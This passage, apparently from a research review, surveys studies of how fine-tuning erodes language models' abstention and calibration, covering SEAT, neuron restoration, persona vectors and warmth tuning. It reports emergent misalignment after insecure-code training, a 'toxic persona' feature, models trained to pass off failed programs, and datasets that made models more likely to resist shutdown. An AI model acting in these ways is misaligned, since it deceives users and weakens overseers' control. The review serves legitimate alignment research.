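Meta also trained its Llama 3 models on examples of declining to answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had the model write questions about passages from its pretraining data and answer each one several times. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta had the model write a refusal and used it in later training. This is close to the "I don't know" relabelling that supporters of the guessing view recommend.

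*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that turning base models into chat models raised their accuracy but made them decline more questions they could have answered. In one comparison, models abstained on 34.5% of the answerable questions. The paper argues that the models had learned a loose rule that "Unknown" is often an acceptable answer when a hard question offers it as an option. If abstention depends this much on a question's layout, changing the layout could plausibly stop models from abstaining.

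### How completely abstention can disappear

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic loss. They first checked that the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B declined questions about things they couldn't know. Then they fine-tuned the models on one of three sets of new facts, covering 20 invented contracts, 200 invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025, which was too recent for either model to know. The models learned to reproduce nearly all the answers.

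To test abstention, they asked 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Human judges counted a reply as abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and showed that the model had understood the question. The table gives the share of replies that passed, for two standard methods and two that try to preserve abstention:

| Model and new facts | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay | SEAT |
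|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, contracts | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3, authors | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.487 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3, news | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.654 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5, contracts | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5, authors | 0.000 | 0.152 | 0.733 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5, news | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.780 | 1.000 |

Replay mixes the new facts with other questions the model can't answer, paired with replies that say so. SEAT is Shen and colleagues' own method.

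They also asked Llama 3 whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's). The untuned model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked who Farrell was. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and after LoRA, "Ringo Starr's." The version trained with replay named Randy Castillo, while the one trained with SEAT declined in much the same way as the untuned model.

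This example counts against blaming the prompt format, because the question is in plain English and the untuned model declined it when it was worded identically. It also shows that the damage can extend beyond the subject of the training data, which consisted entirely of questions about commercial contracts.

#### How SEAT works

SEAT stands for sparse entity-aware tuning. The "sparse" part freezes 80% of the model's weights, chosen at random, and trains only the rest. The "entity-aware" part adds a penalty to the loss:

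$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

Here *x̃* is a training question with a random invented name in place of the original, and γ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. One training question is about the address of a company called Wnzatj SAS, and the answer is 941 Tncnje Way.

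1. The ordinary SFT loss teaches the model this address.
2. SEAT replaces the company's name with another invented name and leaves the rest of the question alone.
3. The penalty grows as the tuned model's response to the altered question moves away from the untuned model's response.

The untuned model usually apologises and explains that it has no information about such a company, so the penalty encourages the tuned model to do the same. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation applied a similar penalty to the training questions themselves, where it conflicted with learning the new answers. Changing the company's name largely avoids that conflict.

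#### What the parts of the method show

Shen and colleagues say that SEAT needs no data about abstention. Its dataset contains none, but the untuned model in effect supplies examples of declining. The penalty alone, without frozen weights, kept abstention at 0.630 for Llama 3 and the contracts. This result fits the guessing view just as well, because the penalty teaches the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

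Freezing weights on its own kept abstention at 0.806, which is harder for the guessing view to explain. The model trained on the same confident answers and nothing encouraged it to decline, yet it still declined most questions about nonexistent things. Confident training answers were therefore not enough to remove abstention, and fine-tuning also had to be able to change most of the weights.

It is less clear whether abstention depends on particular weights. Freezing the 80% of weights that mattered most for abstention preserved it better than freezing a random 80%, at 0.905 against 0.806. A random 80% will include about four-fifths of any group of important weights, so this comparison understates the difference that location might make. However, a softer method, which only penalised changes to the important weights, scored 0.016.

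When Shen and colleagues asked the model with frozen weights for the delivery address in a contract it had never seen, it invented "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels". The fully tuned model gave "953 Aupudl Street", in the style of the made-up addresses in its training data. Only the model trained with SEAT declined to answer. The same thing happened with a question about a warranty period. Two questions are limited evidence, but they suggest two kinds of damage. Large changes to the weights may stop a model from abstaining in general, while confident examples teach it to guess on similar questions.

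Shen and colleagues explain the general loss by changes in the model's activations. Let *A* be the model's average tendency to decline unanswerable questions, *h* its final activation for a question *x*, and *W<sub>U</sub>* the table of weights that turns this activation into scores for the next token. If small changes in those scores cause only small changes in the tendency to decline, then

$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \le L\,\lVert W_U \rVert\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert$$

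where θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and *L* limits how quickly the tendency can change. A model therefore can't lose much abstention unless its activations for unanswerable questions move a long way. Freezing weights did reduce this movement. But a learned habit of guessing would move the activations too, so the inequality doesn't identify the cause.

Abstention has fallen much less in other fine-tuned models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two chat models with versions further fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. One difference is that Shen and colleagues trained their models until they had memorised nearly every new answer.

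### Getting abstention back

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a fine-tuned model's habit of abstaining is easy to recover, as it should be if fine-tuning only hides the habit. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which made it much worse at declining questions with false premises. They then trained it on data that included "I don't know" answers, and it regained much of the lost ability within 60 training steps.

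Probes gave similar results. Shi and colleagues trained them on the untuned model's activations, and the same probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the tuned model. Shen and colleagues report the opposite, based on plots of Llama 3's activations in which the two kinds of question merged after fine-tuning. But these plots show only a few of the many directions a probe can use.

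The fast recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might learn to decline within 60 steps even if it had never done so before. Shi and colleagues didn't try the same training on such a model. The retrained model may also have declined more questions of every kind.

Their later results suggest that the model became more cautious without becoming better at choosing when to decline. Their F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model declines minus the percentage of answerable ones. A model that declines everything has a refusal gap of zero, but its F1 is 67% if half the questions are unanswerable. On the false-premise questions, training on "I don't know" data raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.6%, while the refusal gap shrank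 slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

#### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues' own remedy is to put some of the weights back to their values before fine-tuning. They treat each row of a weight table as a neuron and estimate how much it matters for honesty and for the new task, using 128 examples of each. The estimate, *s*, is the average squared effect that a small change in the neuron's weights has on the loss. Each neuron's priority for restoration is then

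$$r = s_{\text{honesty}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5. If it scores 4 for both, its priority is 0, because restoring it could harm the task. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each layer and restores those neurons only in the 40% of layers where they changed most, which affects 20% of the weights. A final correction adjusts the restored neurons to work with the others, which keep their tuned values.

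The table compares this with three ways of retraining the model on "I don't know" data. One of them is ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single loss. The scores are averages over five tests of abstention, after fine-tuning on HotpotQA or on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Method | F1, HotpotQA | Refusal gap, HotpotQA | HotpotQA accuracy | F1, MedMCQA | Refusal gap, MedMCQA |
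|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.7% | 57.2% | 34.6 points |
| SFT | 70.6% | 33.4 points | 27.1% | 67.0% | 23.7 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.5% | 37.4 points | 29.0% | 67.6% | 29.6 points |
| ORPO | 70.3% | 39.9 points | 29.6% | 70.1% | 44.0 points |
| Restored neurons | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.3% | 73.0% | 46.2 points |

Restoring neurons gave the best scores on both measures, with almost no loss in task performance. Shi and colleagues report that it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty overall. Their main comparison is with the tuned model and leaves out the untuned model's scores, so it shows how much the repair helped more clearly than how much damage remained. Unlike the models in the SEAT experiments, the tuned model had kept much of its tendency to abstain, and even without repair it declined unanswerable questions far more often than answerable ones.

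Without the final correction, restoring the selected neurons raised the HotpotQA model's F1 from 52.0% to 66.0%, while restoring the same number of random neurons raised it only to 54.2%. This difference is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning had overwritten weights that abstention relied on. But restoring the selected neurons raised the refusal gap by only 2 points, to 33.1, so these weights may mostly affect how readily the model declines. The correction, which uses examples of honest answers to bring the model's activations closer to the untuned model's, widened the gap more.

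The same table can be used to test the idea that the new answers only lacked preference judgements. Adding DPO after SFT widened the refusal gap by 4 to 6 points, so judgements seem to help. But restoring neurons worked better and used no new judgements. If the old habit had survived intact and only needed extending to new answers, restoring old weights should have done little.

### An unfiltered model

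The same disagreement arises over models that become harmful after fine-tuning. GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues argue that such a model has lost its restraints and moved back towards being a text predictor. If they are right, the same change could also explain why a fine-tuned model stops saying "I don't know".

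Armstrong and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and found that the model became more like a human and less like an assistant. When a user who described herself as a Muslim asked what it thought of God, part of its reply began "As a Muslim, I must trust". When asked to act drunk, it slurred its words and rambled about Oedipus. Sometimes it returned nothing. The researchers used untuned GPT-4o to judge replies to several such prompts, and it rated the fine-tuned model's replies as much more likely to come from a person.

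One of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment objected that this was the wrong comparison. Models fine-tuned on secure code also became less coherent, but not malicious. To attribute the malice to lost restraints, Armstrong and colleagues would have to show that the insecure-code model had moved closer to a base model than the secure-code one had. They acknowledged that their account did not explain this difference and agreed that the comparison was worth making.

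Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, provides some support for their reading. He compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a version of the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. At each layer *l*, he took the difference between the average activations of the chat and base models,

$$v_l = \mu_l^{\text{chat}} - \mu_l^{\text{base}}$$

and measured how far the insecure-code model lay in this direction. In early layers it was close to the chat model, but in deeper layers it drifted towards the base model. It also gave a sentence about killing people a probability similar to the one the base model gave it, whereas the chat model made the sentence much less likely. But a model can move back in one direction while also moving somewhere new in others, and Giordani did not include a secure-code model in this test.

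#### The reply

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment without removing any safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, so a lack of safety training was not enough to cause the effect. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version did.

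Models can also become misaligned while still refusing harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, fell from 75.5% to 63.5%. Fine-tuning the original model on secure code instead raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.0%.

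These results are strong evidence that a loss of restraints does not fully explain malicious behaviour. They are weaker evidence about invented answers, because fine-tuning could remove a model's tendency to refuse to help with a crime without removing its tendency to admit ignorance, or the reverse. None of these studies measured whether the models still answered "I don't know" when asked about facts they lacked.

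Schreiber and Goldstein's results are also consistent with a milder form of erosion. Models that began better aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. But starting alignment did not predict how much more harm insecure code did than secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that any fine-tuning may damage well-aligned models more easily. Models with higher starting scores may also have more room to drop.

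### Could a guessing habit explain the loss?

Shen et al. and Shi et al. both trained their models on question-and-answer data in which every question had a definite answer. The guessing view predicts that such data will reduce abstention, even if the earlier preference training has no special weakness.

In a controlled experiment, changing a small share of the training answers changed how often models abstained. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, repeatedly fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated which training examples most influenced abstention, then rewrote the answers to 2.5% of the examples while keeping the questions and their order the same. The models declined more of the questions with no known answer when the rewritten answers were examples of declining, and fewer when the rewrites encouraged answering.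 Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect.

Many of the influential examples involved questions that a model should decline. One asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer explained that she was fictional. Another asked whether two obscure musical works were similar, and the original answer confidently compared them. Rewriting answers like these changed how often the model abstained, without any preference training. A dataset full of confident answers could therefore plausibly have stopped the model from abstaining in the SEAT experiments.

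If the guessing view is right and confident answers to such questions teach a model to guess, deleting the worst examples should make it abstain more often. In the same study, however, Luo and colleagues found no reliable increase in abstention. Giving examples more weight in training had equally inconsistent effects. Models seem to need examples of declining to answer, and removing a small number of bad examples is not a substitute.

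The two explanations can also be combined. Fine-tuning on confident answers may cause the changes to the weights that abstention relied on. The frozen-weight result suggests that the same answers do much less general damage when most of the weights can't change, but the invented Brussels address suggests that they can still teach the model to guess on similar questions.

A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a base model and its chat version on the same answers. A base model has no preference training to lose, so if it also became more inclined to guess, something else would have to be responsible. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this test. Both papers use "base model" to mean the chat model before their own fine-tuning.

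Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned both base and chat models, but measured misalignment and truthfulness rather than abstention. Three base models, including DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, were less accurate on TruthfulQA after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in both runs. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B showed a clear drop in only one of its two runs. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model less truthful even when there is no preference training to undo. These studies did not test whether it also makes a base model less likely to abstain when it lacks the answer.

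## The view that fine-tuning changes the kind of speaker the model imitates

A model that learns to predict text by millions of authors has to imitate all of them, from careful textbook writers to people bluffing on forums. On the speaker view, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate the kind of person who would write the fine-tuning examples. If the examples seem to come from a fluent but careless writer, the model should become careless on other subjects too. This could happen to a base model as easily as to a chat model, so it might explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found a loss of truthfulness in models that had no preference training for fine-tuning to undo.

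### From worlds to speakers

An early version of this idea appeared in *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, a December 2022 forum post by Jozdien. The post tried to explain why a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 gave evasive answers when asked whether bugs are real, and why it seemed so confident in them. Jozdien suggested that a base model learns a range of worlds that could have produced its training text. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version on polite, uncontroversial writing, which would be typical only of a world where people always talk like that. On this account, fine-tuning shifted the model towards such worlds and narrowed the range, making the model more confident about which world it was describing. Jozdien had only "middling confidence" in this explanation and worried that it might explain too much. It also concerns confidence about what kind of text to write, which is different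 from confidence about a fact.

Some later evidence points to narrowing, but not from every kind of fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code had fewer independent directions in its internal representations than either the original model or a model fine-tuned on secure code.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems in pretraining, and that later training refines one character, the Assistant. They suggest predicting a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training should make the Assistant more like that character.

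In terms of probability, this resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid D) \propto P(s)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

Here *s* is a kind of speaker, *D* is the training set, and *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are its prompts and answers. Suppose a model initially assigns a 5% probability to a careless speaker and 95% to a careful one, and each training answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from the careless one. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the careless speaker's probability to 75%. After 20 examples it is over 99%. Weak evidence can add up this way even if no single example looks bad. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, and it can also fit the examples by teaching the model a rule for one subject without changing the kind of speaker it imitates.

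A model could also invent facts while imitating a careful speaker. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Similarly, a model may invent a birthday because it is imitating someone who makes things up, or because it is imitating an expert who would know the date when the model itself does not. Gao described this second case in 2021. It is very close to the guessing view, so experiments with unfamiliar facts can't easily separate the two views.

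### Truthful and untruthful speakers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that sources that are truthful on one subject tend to be truthful on others, and share features such as a formal style. A model could learn to recognise these sources and write like them.

To test this, they fine-tuned the Alpaca model on questions from TruthfulQA, with either true answers or common misconceptions. The test questions were about unrelated facts, so the model couldn't reuse the answers it had learned. As controls, they fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from two ordinary question-and-answer datasets.

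| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, a second test of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (web questions) | 37.8% | 49.2% |

Training on false answers made the model less truthful on both tests. Training on true answers made it much more truthful on TruthfulQA, but the improvement on the second test, which had only 83 questions, was within the margin of error. Part of the TruthfulQA improvement could also come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer on that test.

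The speaker view doesn't easily explain the trivia result. Joshi and colleagues expected fine-tuning on trivia not to change truthfulness, because trivia questions rarely have a popular wrong answer that would reveal what kind of speaker is answering. Instead, truthfulness fell by almost 15 points. The guessing view could explain the drop if Alpaca didn't know many of the trivia answers, but nobody checked whether it knew them.

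Joshi and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch on arithmetic written by simulated speakers, some reliable and some not. Whichever speaker the model was imitating, probes could recover both the right answer and the unreliable speakers' answer from its activations. The model seemed to compute both answers and then select one. If large models do the same, a change of speaker could make a model give wrong answers while the right ones are still present in its activations. But the study deliberately covered only falsehoods that people had already written down. It left out those that models make up, as when a model gives a birthday it never learned and so has no right answer to select.

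### What narrow training does to factual answers

Evidence for the speaker view comes from training on one narrow subject. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. According to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model then behaved on unrelated subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Marks and colleagues add that it gave the number of US states as 38.

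The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, so the model had not made that number up. It had probably retained the fact that there are now 50 states, but it gave an answer that suited a different speaker. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can change factual answers on many subjects at once without teaching the model anything about those subjects. It doesn't show that imitating a new speaker makes a model fabricate.

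Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that such effects are easy to produce. They searched automatically for sets of about 150 examples that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona. They found 6,575 such sets using a small Qwen model. Of the sets that produced the nineteenth-century persona, 85% also did so in all five other models they tried. But the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

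Imagining who wrote a dataset, and so what sort of speaker it suggests, is evidently an unreliable safety check. In a test on 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that each dataset caused. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and a GPT-5.6 model was right 86% of the time. This doesn't refute the speaker view, because the search had favoured datasets with unpredictable effects.

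Some apparent changes of character may occur simply because the model declines fewer questions after fine-tuning. Two-thirds of the datasets in that test made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Ye and colleagues believe this is because fine-tuning made the model more likely to engage with the question, where the untuned model often replied with a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

#### Emergent misalignment and facts

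The speaker view naturally explains why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, an effect others attribute to a loss of restraints. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a program without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers suggest only that the speaker follows instructions, and Marks and colleagues report that the broad misalignment disappears. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the added request works only if its meaning fits the behaviour.

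Fine-tuning can teach a model to imitate a new character, not just switch it to one it already knows. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned on stories about people picked up the characters' traits, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Probably no familiar character in the original training data had that habit.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the malicious speaker in GPT-4o's activations, using a sparse autoencoder to break them down into many separate features. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

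However, strengthening this feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, so a model can take on a worse character without becoming less accurate. Strengthening a different feature, which responds to sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors.

The results were different for questions about events after GPT-4o's training data ended, where any specific answer would be an invention. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o invent more of these answers. Fine-tuning it on examples of cheating at programming tasks also led to more invention than fine-tuning it on honest attempts. This is some of the best evidence that training can encourage invention without supplying unfamiliar facts. But training a model to pass off a failed program as a success is quite similar to training it to guess. Also, o3-mini did not invent more answers when Wang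 and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat.

Training on ordinary human mistakes may not lead a model to imitate a bad speaker. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on real people's poor answers to maths questions and on insecure code from real projects. This barely activated the toxic persona feature, and misalignment was negligible as long as the models remained coherent. They didn't measure whether these models invented more facts.

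### A direction for hallucination

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to measure a model's movement towards a speaker who makes things up. Researchers start with a plain description of a trait and write instructions that encourage or discourage it. For example, *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the instruction "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty". They then record the model's activations as it answers under each kind of instruction. As Lambert explains, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

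$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

According to Marks and colleagues, both fine-tuning data and instructions in a prompt can move a model along these vectors, so they argue that fine-tuning works much like asking the model to play a part. The vectors also appear well before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they change the most early in pretraining and keep developing until it ends.

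But a vector that tracks made-up answers does not necessarily cause them. The instructions contrast making up an answer with admitting ignorance, so the vector would reflect that difference whatever produced it. If fine-tuning had only taught a model to guess, its activations would probably shift in the same direction.

Steering during training better tests whether fine-tuning encourages fabrication mainly through this direction. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the added vector already pushes the model to fabricate, training should change the weights less in that direction. If the hypothesis is right, the finished model should fabricate much less than one fine-tuned without the vector.

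Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried this on three chat models while fine-tuning them on examples of hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning on examples of a trait (they also tested sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear) raised its score from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results for hallucination, along with how often the models complied with harmful requests:

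| Model | Hallucination score, strongest steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering prevented some of the hallucination but far more of the harmful compliance. The hallucination examples had also made the models much more compliant than the sycophancy examples had (61% versus 8% in Llama). Both results make sense if the hallucination examples taught a general habit of answering instead of declining, and the vector captures part of that habit. The speaker view can also account for them, because a reckless person might both make things up and help with a crime.

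The high scores that remained suggest the models could learn to fabricate without moving along this vector. But Tang and colleagues steered only one layer and ran each condition once, so stronger or better-placed steering might have worked. The vector does have some causal influence, since subtracting it from the untuned models brought their hallucination scores below 6%, although Llama's answers became much less coherent.

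Lower hallucination scores also don't mean more correct answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a direction that helped detect hallucinations in seven models, but steering along it at six strengths never turned a wrong answer into a right one. *HACK* (2025) found that steering helped only with errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. A model that imitates a more careful speaker could therefore recover some facts it had stopped giving, but could only decline to answer about facts it never had.

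### True examples in a different voice

The clearest way to test the speaker view is to fine-tune a model on examples that sound sloppy but contain only true facts that the model has already learned. If the speaker view is right, the model should then fabricate more. The guessing view predicts no increase, because the model has already learned every answer, and the interference view predicts none, because there are no new facts to disturb the old ones. If fine-tuning simply weakens preference training, sloppy and careful versions of the examples should do similar damage.

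The experiments closest to testing this view have changed how warm the answers sound. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. The chance of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four tests, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions.

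They then fine-tuned two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Compared with the original models, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Asking the untuned models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently. These results suggest that the warm tone caused the additional errors, as the speaker view predicts.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and also trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. These often did as much harm as the warm ones:

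| Model | Trivia: untuned | Trivia: original replies | Trivia: warm replies | TruthfulQA: untuned | TruthfulQA: original replies | TruthfulQA: warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 64% | 60% | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Training on the warm replies hurt trivia scores more than training on the originals in two models and less in the third. On TruthfulQA, it did no more harm than training on the originals in any of the three. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used for training and the short factual questions in the tests. When they trained Llama on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm answers did not change its scores on either test.

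The cold replies in the earlier study are arguably a better control than the original replies, because they were rewritten as the warm ones were, while the original replies differ in more than tone. But the newer results show that a model can lose accuracy without any deliberate change of speaker, and that a warm tone doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

Tone may affect honesty more than recall. In the experiment with examples that resembled the tests, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also measured whether the models stuck to their beliefs under pressure to say something else. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% after training on uniformly warm answers, but only to 42% when the tone suited the subject. Qwen and DeepSeek also scored lower after training on the uniformly warm answers. With the larger set of conversations, however, all three models scored higher after training on the warm replies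 than after training on the original ones.

Warmth is also a poor proxy for sloppiness, because a warm speaker may give a wrong answer to avoid upsetting someone, which is different from making up a date they don't know. Neither study separated questions by whether the models had learned the answers, so most of the added errors could involve facts the models still stored.

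## Preference training as a source of overconfidence

A fifth view is that the chat model was already overconfident before fine-tuning, whereas the first four explanations mostly start from a trustworthy model that fine-tuning damages. Preference training favours answers that sound sure, and the tests developers use to compare models favour guessing. If this view is right, fine-tuning that undoes preference training would not necessarily worsen calibration and might even improve it.

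The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Two charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. Confidence and accuracy nearly matched before reinforcement learning but clearly differed afterwards. The charts couldn't show what caused the change, because they covered only one model and OpenAI kept most details of its training secret. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open-weight models.

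### Base models against their chat versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took the probability that a model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. They tested each chat model twice, first with the same plain prompt as the base model and then in the chat format, which marks the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The table gives the ECE:

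| Model | Base | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.74 points of ECE. Accuracy rose in all six models, so a loss of factual knowledge can't explain the worse calibration.

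But "instruction tuning" here covers all the training between the base model and the chat model, including SFT. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) separated the stages by testing three related models: Mistral 7B, a version with SFT only, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They attribute the difference to the loss functions. Pretraining and SFT use a "proper" loss, which is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches how often that answer occurs, but DPO does not use a proper loss.

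Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also worsen calibration without any preference training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on instruction data alone and tested them on exam questions in 42 languages. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 44%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) tripled, from 0.023 to about 0.07. Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.185 with one dataset and 0.317 with another. On questions in Yoruba, a language missing from the tuning data, confidence rose with no gain in accuracy.

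The two studies are compatible, because a proper loss encourages calibration only on data like the training answers, and exam questions in Yoruba are very different from those. Mistral 7B's calibration also worsened the least among the three models, with its ECE rising from 0.041 to 0.053 or 0.066. Using Mistral in the earlier comparison may therefore have made SFT seem less harmful to calibration than it usually is.

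A high ECE sometimes means only that a model's probabilities are too extreme, which rescaling can often fix. A model whose uncertainty poorly separates its right answers from its wrong ones is harder to fix. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this separation in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. It sampled 12 answers to each trivia question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. This measure predicted errors better for the base model (AUROC 0.875) than for the chat model (0.792).

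They then spread the 12 samples over six rewordings of each question. The chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836, while the base model's rose only slightly, to 0.881. The chat model's apparent certainty therefore depended partly on the exact wording of the question, and rewording it recovered some of the missing information about the model's uncertainty.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question and one of the four options as the answer, in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

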